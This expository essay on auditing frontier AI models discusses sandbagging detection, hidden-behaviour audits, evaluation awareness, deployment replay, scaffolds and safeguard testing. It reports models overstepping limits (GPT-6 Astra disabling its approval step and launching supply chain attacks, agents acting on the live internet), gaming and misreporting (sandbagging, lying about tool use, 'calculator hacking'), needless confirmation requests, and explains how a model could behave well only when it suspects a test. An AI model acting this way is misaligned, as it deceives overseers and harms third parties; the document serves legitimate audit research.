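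*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind exercise at the AI Security Institute. One group prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second group of three or four people had to work out which models were underperforming.

In the first phase, the searchers had 160 person-hours. They could read records of the tests, prompt the models however they liked and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train them. They classified one model out of five correctly. They suspected one of the two underperformers, but they also suspected all three harmless models, and they were confident about deploying only the other underperformer.

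In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught the underperformer they had missed and cleared one of the harmless models, but they stopped suspecting the underperformer they had caught before. They judged two of the five models correctly, while random guessing would get two or three right.

The training worked much better than this score suggests. Training on one correct example from the relevant test restored full performance in both underperforming models. The searchers ran out of time to try this on every model and test, and later analysis suggests that with more time they would have caught the second underperforming model. But training also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

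An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do can train every model on a few correct examples before measuring it, without having to decide whether it was sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* cautions that this may be infeasible for messy, open-ended tasks, where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. Such training also requires access that outside testers often don't have.

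Taylor and colleagues gave the first group every chance to make the underperformance hard to find, so the test resembles a dishonest developer trying to fool an auditor more than a fault that arises by accident. They say they cannot estimate a detection rate because they had only one team of searchers and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round.

### Searching for planted faults

Researchers have run similar exercises with other faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams detected a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviors.

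In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five models correctly.

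The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An auditor who publishes only averages could therefore miss a fault even when the records contain evidence of it.

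Treutlein and colleagues did not train the models to hide what they were doing, and they present the result as a test of the easy case. The sample is also small. Even if the researcher had only a 37 percent chance of catching each such model, they would catch three out of three about 5 percent of the time.

In AuditBench, a larger study, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit to it. Some behaviors were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain situations, such as a bias toward Russia's interests in policy discussions. An automated investigator then questioned each model, made ten guesses at its hidden behavior, and succeeded if any guess was right.

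With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that examined a model's internal activity did less well. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the fault into the model and trained the model to conceal it. The average success rate across tools was 51 percent for the easiest type of model and 22 percent for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

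An evaluation can also miss a planted behavior because the model rarely shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models with prompts that should trigger their planted behaviors. Only 7 showed the behavior more than half the time and clearly more often than an ordinary model. The ordinary model was Qwen3-14B, which suggests that the 13 were the smaller versions in the collection. Sheshadri and colleagues got their main results from larger models, all of which showed their planted behaviors more strongly than the original model did.

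### From planted faults to natural ones

A detection rate shows how much a clean audit should change someone's mind. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a certain kind of fault, and *d* the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that the model has the fault after a clean result is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

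Suppose *p* is 20 percent. If an audit catches 58 percent of such faults, AuditBench's best overall rate, a clean result lowers the probability to about 9.5 percent. At the 22 percent rate for the hardest models, the probability falls only to about 16 percent. An audit would have to catch 95 percent of such faults to lower it to about 1 percent.

False alarms make a clean result less common and can also change what it means. In the first phase of the AI Security Institute's exercise, the searchers suspected every harmless model, so the one model they cleared had to be a faulty one. AuditBench can't show how often investigators would suspect harmless models, because all of its models have planted behaviors and the investigator knows there is something to find. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is, and may stop looking sooner.

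Repeating the audit would mostly find the same faults, because the successes in AuditBench were concentrated in certain behaviors. With plain chat, the investigator found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely noticed that a model gave only positive feedback when the user was an Anthropic researcher. Five runs would all miss a fault only about 11 percent of the time if each had an independent 35.5 percent chance of finding it, and that condition does not hold here. Using a different method would help more. Varied prompts, for example, exposed the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers in most runs on some of the models.

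It is also unclear whether natural faults are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a fault changes a small part of the model and may leave clear traces, while a fault that develops gradually over long training may be more diffuse. On the other hand, nobody has tried to hide most natural faults. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that decides to underperform through its own reasoning might reveal this in that reasoning, or might adapt to resist the auditor.

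An auditor can't assume that the detection rate for one kind of planted fault applies to whatever may be wrong with a real model. But the auditor can run the same audit on models with several kinds of planted faults, mixed with harmless models, and publish the rates for each kind next to the result for the real model. A buyer has little reason to trust a clean result if the audit misses most of the planted faults. If it catches nearly all of them with few false alarms, a clean result is good evidence against faults of those kinds, but not against faults that nobody thought to plant.

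## Whether models behave in tests as they do in use

An audit can catch nearly every planted fault and still miss one that appears only outside tests. Suppose a model detects whether each request comes from a test, responds safely if it does, and otherwise helps people make weapons. Its test record would be identical to that of a model that behaves well everywhere, no matter how many requests the testers sent. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that similarly recognized emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

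The example is extreme, but it shows that an auditor can apply test results to real use only by assuming that the model's behavior doesn't depend on whatever marks a request as a test. Without that assumption, the rule of three bounds only the model's failure rate during testing.

Evaluators call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested evaluation awareness. People often use the term for three different things, each of which needs its own evidence:

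- **The model can tell a test from real use.** Researchers can check this by showing it records of both and asking which is which.
- **The model says so in its reasoning,** the text that many models write before they answer. Researchers can check this by reading the text.
- **The model behaves differently because of it.** To check this, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and keep everything else the same.

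A model's ability to detect a test undermines the audit only if the model then behaves differently than it would in use. A model can detect a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave as usual.

### Why dangerous situations are hard to fake

There is a general argument that a capable enough model will always be able to recognize some tests. A test of dangerous conduct must be harmless. Testers can't put an agent in charge of a real power station to find out whether it would sabotage it, so they build an imitation. A model that can tell it could do real damage can then infer that it is probably not in a test.

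A model with harmful goals wouldn't always have to tell correctly whether it was being tested. It could behave well whenever it was unsure and do harm only in the few cases where it was sure it was in real use, and no safe test would contain such a case.

Attempts to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use run into the same problem. Testers could build two scenarios, one made to look like a test and the other like real use, and see whether the model behaves differently. But both have to be harmless, so a clever model could correctly treat both as tests. Failing to tell the scenarios apart would show that a model can't tell a test from real use only if the scenarios were at least as easy to distinguish. To establish that, testers would need to know every clue that real use provides, including ones they overlooked, such as a date long after the model's release.

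The argument applies more to agents than to chatbots. A chatbot's dangerous instructions do harm only when somebody follows them, so a tester can discard them without anything in the conversation revealing it. An agent acts on its surroundings and sees the results, so testers have to fake those results convincingly. The argument also concerns models that intend harm and wait for an opportunity, since a merely careless model has no reason to wait.

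### How well models recognize tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured whether models can tell when they are being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied the same measure to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A fresh copy of the model read the full transcript of an exchange and judged whether it came from a test or from ordinary use.

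GPT-5.2 correctly labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each group of tests, whether the tests were public or private and whether they measured ability or conduct. It also wrongly labeled 5.4 percent of 300,000 real conversations as tests. Many of these came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

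On tests for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge), GPT-5.2 misclassified only about one record in 10,000 as real use. If it had a hidden rule to misbehave whenever it classified an exchange as real, an audit with 2,000 of these test scenarios would have about an 18 percent chance of detecting any misbehavior, although the model would misbehave in about 95 percent of real conversations.

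There is no sign that GPT-5.2 has such a rule, and the calculation assumes that the model's task is easier than it would be in practice. GPT-5.2 judged finished records when researchers asked it to, but a model in the middle of a task has seen only part of the exchange and may never consider the question.

### What models say in their reasoning

Williams and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment in 26.8 percent of runs on the scheming tests and 0.018 percent of real conversations. But nearly all the mentions came from a single test about sabotage, where the rate was 44 percent. On eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned being tested, even though it recognized almost every record from those eight as a test when asked. An auditor who searched the reasoning for such remarks would have concluded that the model hadn't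 noticed it was being tested on those eight.

A broader measure counts any reasoning about how the model is overseen or scored, which researchers call metagaming. GPT-5.2 did this in 62 percent of runs on the scheming tests and 76 percent on tests of cheating. It also did so in 29 percent of runs on SWE-Bench, an ordinary test of programming ability. The rate in real conversations was 0.12 percent.

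Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. They want researchers to study this awareness while that is still possible with current models.

### Whether awareness changes behavior

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in real use, in a November 2026 study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test measured whether a model respects warnings. They took comparable real-use situations from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

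All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test therefore made the models look more dangerous than they were, whereas evaluators usually fear that a test will make models look safer than they are.

The models' reasoning suggests an explanation. Depending on the model, it mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and 5 to 24 percent of real ones. The overall success rate was 46.1 percent, but it was 61.3 percent when the reasoning correctly described the test as being about respecting warnings, and 22.8 percent when it described the test as being about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker. A warning that arrives through a tool can look like a planted instruction, so a model may ignore it if its reasoning treats obeying as a way to lose marks.

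These results don't prove that the guess caused the behavior, since the models may have guessed correctly more often when the warning was clearer. Hsu and Arnesen also say they could only roughly match tests to real cases, so some of the gap may come from the tests being harder. Still, if a wrong guess can lower a safety score, a right one can raise it, so an auditor can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed margin from every score.

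A cleaner experiment would change only one of the model's beliefs and keep the task the same. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) did this for a related belief, the model's belief about who the user is. Coding tools often give the model this information. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, shows it the email address of the user's account.

The researchers, who work with Transluce, invented accounts for 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, made-up people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They used each identity to give the model the same four kinds of task. The model had to predict how it would act in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a request that might be harmful.

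The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary users that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problem. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of ten, and it refused borderline requests about as often.

The effects were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest overall effects.

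Claude seldom mentioned any of this in its reasoning, which referred to recognizing the user in 0.84 percent of runs and to being evaluated in 1.5 percent. The researchers then compared Askell's identity with ordinary ones on 24 models from several companies. Twenty-two reported less confidence in their own conduct when the user appeared to be Askell, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned recognizing her. GLM-4.6 did so in 64 percent of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 percent. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 percent, though her identity still affected their behavior. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 percent.

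The experiment was about models recognizing a user, not a test, and shifts of one or two points wouldn't change the conclusions of many audits. But it shows that a model can change its behavior in response to a detail unrelated to the task, without any trace of this in its reasoning. Test designers usually fill their scenarios with made-up people and companies, so they would miss any reaction to real ones. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

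### Making tests more realistic

To remove clues that a scenario is a test, testers can replace exam-style questions with ordinary requests, fill a fake company's files with believable clutter, and make the tools fail as often as real tools do. If the model remarks that a scenario looks staged, they can go back a few steps and try a different version. But going back this way selects for scenarios in which the model doesn't say it suspects a test, and GPT-5.2 recognized many tests without saying so.

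An auditor also can't assume that a test that was realistic for last year's models will be realistic for newer ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that newer models detect tests more easily. According to Infobae, the more powerful ones detect inconsistent answers from tools, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain reaction. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out plans for a six-week outside review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.

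### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's main alternative is to use material that is already real. It calls these tests production evaluations or deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
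4. Settle on a list of misbehaviors and an automated grader for each. The rate at which the grader flags replies is the forecast for real use.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The last step sets this apart from most safety testing, because the developer makes a forecast that could be wrong and then checks whether it was.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The model had almost no sign that the replays were tests. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1 percent of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. A model with the hidden rule described earlier would therefore misbehave in about 95 percent of replays, and the testers would see it at once.

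OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the problem would get better or worse in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, was right in 7 of 13.

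For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the results, though they had improved the method after the model's release. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
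| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast, that lying about tools would triple, is impressive because it was made before anyone had looked at real use. The last forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. That forecast was off by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction.

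On average, the replay method did about as well as guessing that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It beat that guess for 11 of the 20 behaviors, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least half. Those cases matter most, but a developer doesn't know in advance which they will be.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Williams and colleagues showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which reproduced much of the error. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering can fix much of the problem.

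Even a forecast that matches the result perfectly can be wrong, because the same graders produce both. If a grader misses half of all lies before release and half afterward, the two rates will agree and both will be too low. Agreement shows that behavior carried over from the replay to real use, but someone still has to check separately that the grader measures the right thing.

### What replay leaves out

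The forecasts cover only the traffic that OpenAI sampled. The main study used ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's API. A hospital that builds its own product on the model would therefore learn little from the forecasts.

The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate could happen almost 5,000 times daily. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10 percent chance of containing it. Testers could oversample the riskiest conversations and correct for the oversampling afterward, but that would not reveal dangers that no old conversation triggers.

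Replaying old logs misses dangers that come from a new model's new abilities, because the logs don't contain the requests those abilities attract. The logs also don't contain attacks invented after the release. Each replay covers only one reply, so it can miss harm that builds up as the user and the new model respond to each other, though early experiments with longer replays did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

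Agents are the hardest case. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools, and its next step depends on what they return. Testers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might cause the damage they are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services.

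One test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real ending to a session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulation lacked the extra material, the judge chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time. With all of the material, it chose wrongly 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that the method can work for agents, at least against a judge as capable as GPT-5.4. The model under test, GPT-5.5, is newer and might notice things that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI has since warned that models may detect a replay if the simulated tools return inconsistent results, according to Infobae. An agent could also check whether its actions had real effects by looking for them on systems that the simulator can read but not change.

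Auditors disagree about how much to rely on evidence from real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that test environments cannot be trusted alone and that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that they are watching. Steinhardt objected that sampling random interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Replay answers part of his objection because it happens before release. In a retrospective check, the automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. But that was a single, fairly common behavior in a familiar kind of conversation.

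Outside auditors generally can't get the conversations they would need, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues instead tried 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With this substitute, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An auditor could use this method to find large problems, but not to certify a failure rate.

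### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. They look for a pattern in its internal activity that separates tests from ordinary conversation, then weaken that pattern during a test. If the model behaves worse, its good behavior probably depended in part on recognizing the test.

Anthropic weakened patterns linked to a model's awareness of being tested in its automated behavioral audits, according to a system card passage in the online discussion thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Weakening one pattern, called "Testing vs. Conversation," moderately increased misaligned behavior and made the model mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned behavior was then higher than the ordinary rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Other awareness patterns and random changes had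 much smaller effects.

The random changes serve as a control, because interfering with a model's internals can make it behave oddly for reasons unrelated to tests. Since the random changes had little effect, the result is fairly strong evidence that awareness of being tested was preventing some misbehavior. The increase in misbehavior was moderate, so most of this model's good behavior did not depend on that one pattern.

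An auditor could report both rates, with and without the suppression, and treat the gap as a warning. The higher rate still isn't an upper limit on misbehavior in real use. The model may represent the idea of a test in several ways, and weakening one could leave the others intact. To find out whether the suppressed rate is the better forecast, someone would have to compare it with what the model does after release. Replay and suppression could be checked against the same records, and an auditor would have more reason to trust them if they agreed. (Training on correct answers, the main remedy for deliberate underperformance, addresses hidden ability and not hidden conduct.)

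### Selsam's warning and Mallen's reassurance

In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. In the same NPR report, Alex Mallen called evidence that current models don't have long-term goals "really good news."

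Selsam and Mallen can both be right, because Selsam describes a trend, while Mallen describes today's models and one particular danger. Some of the evidence on Mallen's claim also doesn't depend on fooling the model. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, which would be strange for a model protecting a long-term plan. But Mallen's claim doesn't cover other dangers, since a model can do a lot of damage with no goals beyond its current task.

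Selsam's worry is strongest where evaluators rely on a model's written reasoning. Zhong and colleagues found that newer models write less about what they have detected, though their behavior still changes. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may skip important steps in their reasoning or learn to obscure their intent. Replay would still work for hateful or violent content, which a grader can see in the reply, but it would work less well for deception, because OpenAI's graders identify some lies from contradictions between the model's reasoning and its answer.

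## Whether the system tested is the system in use

OpenAI's replay forecasts showed that the same model can behave differently in different software. People use a system, which combines the model (the trained network) with instructions, tools, safeguards and an interface, and companies build many systems on each model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for testing one component in isolation and treating the result as enough to judge the whole.

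The system a buyer uses can differ from the one the auditor tested in its instructions, permissions, scaffold or safeguards. The buyer may have trained the model further, and the developer may have updated it since the test. Any of these differences can raise or lower the risk.

### Instructions and permissions

Most AI products give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt for claude.ai, its chat product, improved the way Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A company that builds its own product on the model writes its own prompt, and may leave out such instructions or even tell the model to behave worse. When it judged the harm to be low, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to lie.

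Even telling a model to keep going can raise its score. ExploitBench, a hacking test, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and counts how many of 16 milestones toward a full exploit it reaches. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 milestones when it could stop at any point, and 12.61 when the test software responded to each early stop with a message to keep trying, which any attacker could also send.

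An agent's permissions determine how far its mistakes can spread. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. An agent on a sealed network might have attempted the same things but couldn't have reached anyone.

An agent may also change its own permissions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulation by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra enabled every available action, turned off the approval step for each one, and then scheduled an automated job. An auditor who records only the permissions an agent starts with would miss such a change.

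### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's organizers published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The scores differed mainly because the model was run with different scaffolds.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both scaffolds. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

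| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between scaffolds ranges from 36 to about 80 points. With OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort, Astra still beat its best standard score by 34 points. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a user wouldn't have to pay more for the stronger system.

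OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official scaffold, but Sol solved all six levels with the two memory features on.

For an auditor, the standard scaffold's score is better for comparing companies' models, while the Provider Adapter's score is closer to what a customer can get from Astra. ARC Prize now reports and labels both, but people who repeat the scores can easily leave the labels out. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, even though Sol had used the standard scaffold and Astra had not. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard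 scaffold.

Puzzle games don't measure danger, and hacking and biology tests may not all show an 80-point gap. But a scaffold that makes a model more capable generally also makes it more useful to attackers, though it may reduce accidents caused by incompetence.

### An attack rate with the filters off

In September 2026 AISI reported on a simulated security test it had run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. Astra was supposed to stay within a defined scope, but in 29.2 percent of runs it completed a supply chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security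 reviews.

AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. A human supervisor might have said no, but Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation.

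The figure of 29.2 percent therefore applies to Astra without those filters. If the filters stopped 99 percent of such attacks, about 3 runs in 1,000 would still end in one. If they stopped 90 percent, about 29 would. A buyer can't tell from a test with the filters off which rate is closer to the truth.

OpenAI's own tests rank the models in the opposite order. One test was based on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond its authorized target in this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra drew 34 serious flags and Sol drew 73, according to Socket.

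OpenAI and AISI used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. OpenAI's first test, for example, checked whether the model would overstep when given a difficult or impossible task. But an auditor who wrote "Astra respects its limits better than Sol" would be right about OpenAI's two tests and wrong about AISI's.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic sells the same model weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the general public. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic limits direct access to people and organizations it has vetted.

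Mythos 5.1 and Fable are very different products on hacking tasks. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, to write exploits for known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, in a test setup that lacked some of the browser's defenses. It produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. In Fable, a probe of the model's internal activity screens all requests, and a second model examines those that the probe flags. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request that the filters block.

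The filters fired consistently in all of Anthropic's hacking tests. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable's hacking ability is nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, and it publishes no separate hacking scores for Fable. A hacking test of Fable as sold would largely measure Opus 4.8, an older model.

Someone who calls "the model" safe from misuse by hackers could mean any of three things:

- **The weights lack the ability.** The Firefox result makes this hard to believe.
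- **Fable is safe in the hands of the public.** This depends on the filters, because a request that gets past them reaches the full model. Anthropic considers getting past its cyber safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible.
- **Mythos is safe in the hands of its approved users.** This depends largely on how well Anthropic vets them and protects their accounts, which no test of the model can establish.

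A certificate has to specify which of these it means, since the evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

### Reporting both results

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argue that companies should test models both with and without safeguards and publish both results. A model may give no dangerous help because it lacks the ability or because it refuses to use it. If it lacks the ability, the result is no evidence that the safeguards would hold in a more capable successor. If it refuses, someone could still get the help by jailbreaking the model, fine-tuning it or stealing its weights.

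They illustrated this with four models that are now old. They estimated each model's ability with multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger safety filters. They then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
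|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1's results resemble GPT-4o's on the first test and Gemini's on the second, so it takes both tests to show that o1 had the knowledge and withheld it. Bowen and colleagues concluded that o1 seemed safe to offer through a service that OpenAI controls, provided OpenAI kept the weights secure. They don't present this as a formal safety evaluation. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so the questions were only a stand-in for testing those versions, and they chose their cutoffs for high risk arbitrarily.

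A company can fairly object that testing a model without safeguards makes its product look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI made a similar point in December 2026, after AISI published another test of how well OpenAI's models can hack. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. The best answer to this objection is to publish the result with safeguards as well.

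### Further training by customers

Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own examples. A hospital might use it to make a model send urgent cases to a doctor, which would lower the risk. But fine-tuning can also weaken behavior that an auditor tested, such as the model's refusals, which are a product of training too. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, without safeguards, for testing.

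A very small amount of training can change a model's behavior, as the AI Security Institute found with its underperforming models. However, that exercise concerned hidden ability rather than refusals.

More direct evidence comes from biological models whose weights anyone can download. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of such a model by filtering its training data. This should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, since the model never learns the material. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in protein models, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning." The wording is cautious, and the result may not apply to chatbots. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a safeguard in the weights will still work after a customer fine-tunes the model.

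Where that training takes place also matters. A developer that fine-tunes a model for customers on its own servers can keep its filters in place around the fine-tuned model, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

### Updates after the test

AISI's December test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted route for an attacker. In every run, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take control of the network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With the update, the median run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the cost from $429 to $168, a difference that a pass/fail result would not show. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network.

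An update can also lower risk, such as by fixing a weakness, or change how the model responds in ways nobody intended. In 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users.

Safeguards can change faster than models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to limit the model's help with developing advanced AI without telling the user, for instance by modifying the prompt. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic abandoned this plan within 48 hours after strong criticism and had Opus 4.8 visibly take over instead. Anthropic then removed a footnote from its system card about how aligned models were with the earlier safeguard in place, because the finding had become irrelevant within days of publication, and recorded the removal in the card's list of changes.

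### Findings with conditions

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings and the conditions under which those findings are valid, and that findings expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and would review the system after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would track changes in the system's settings and behavior.

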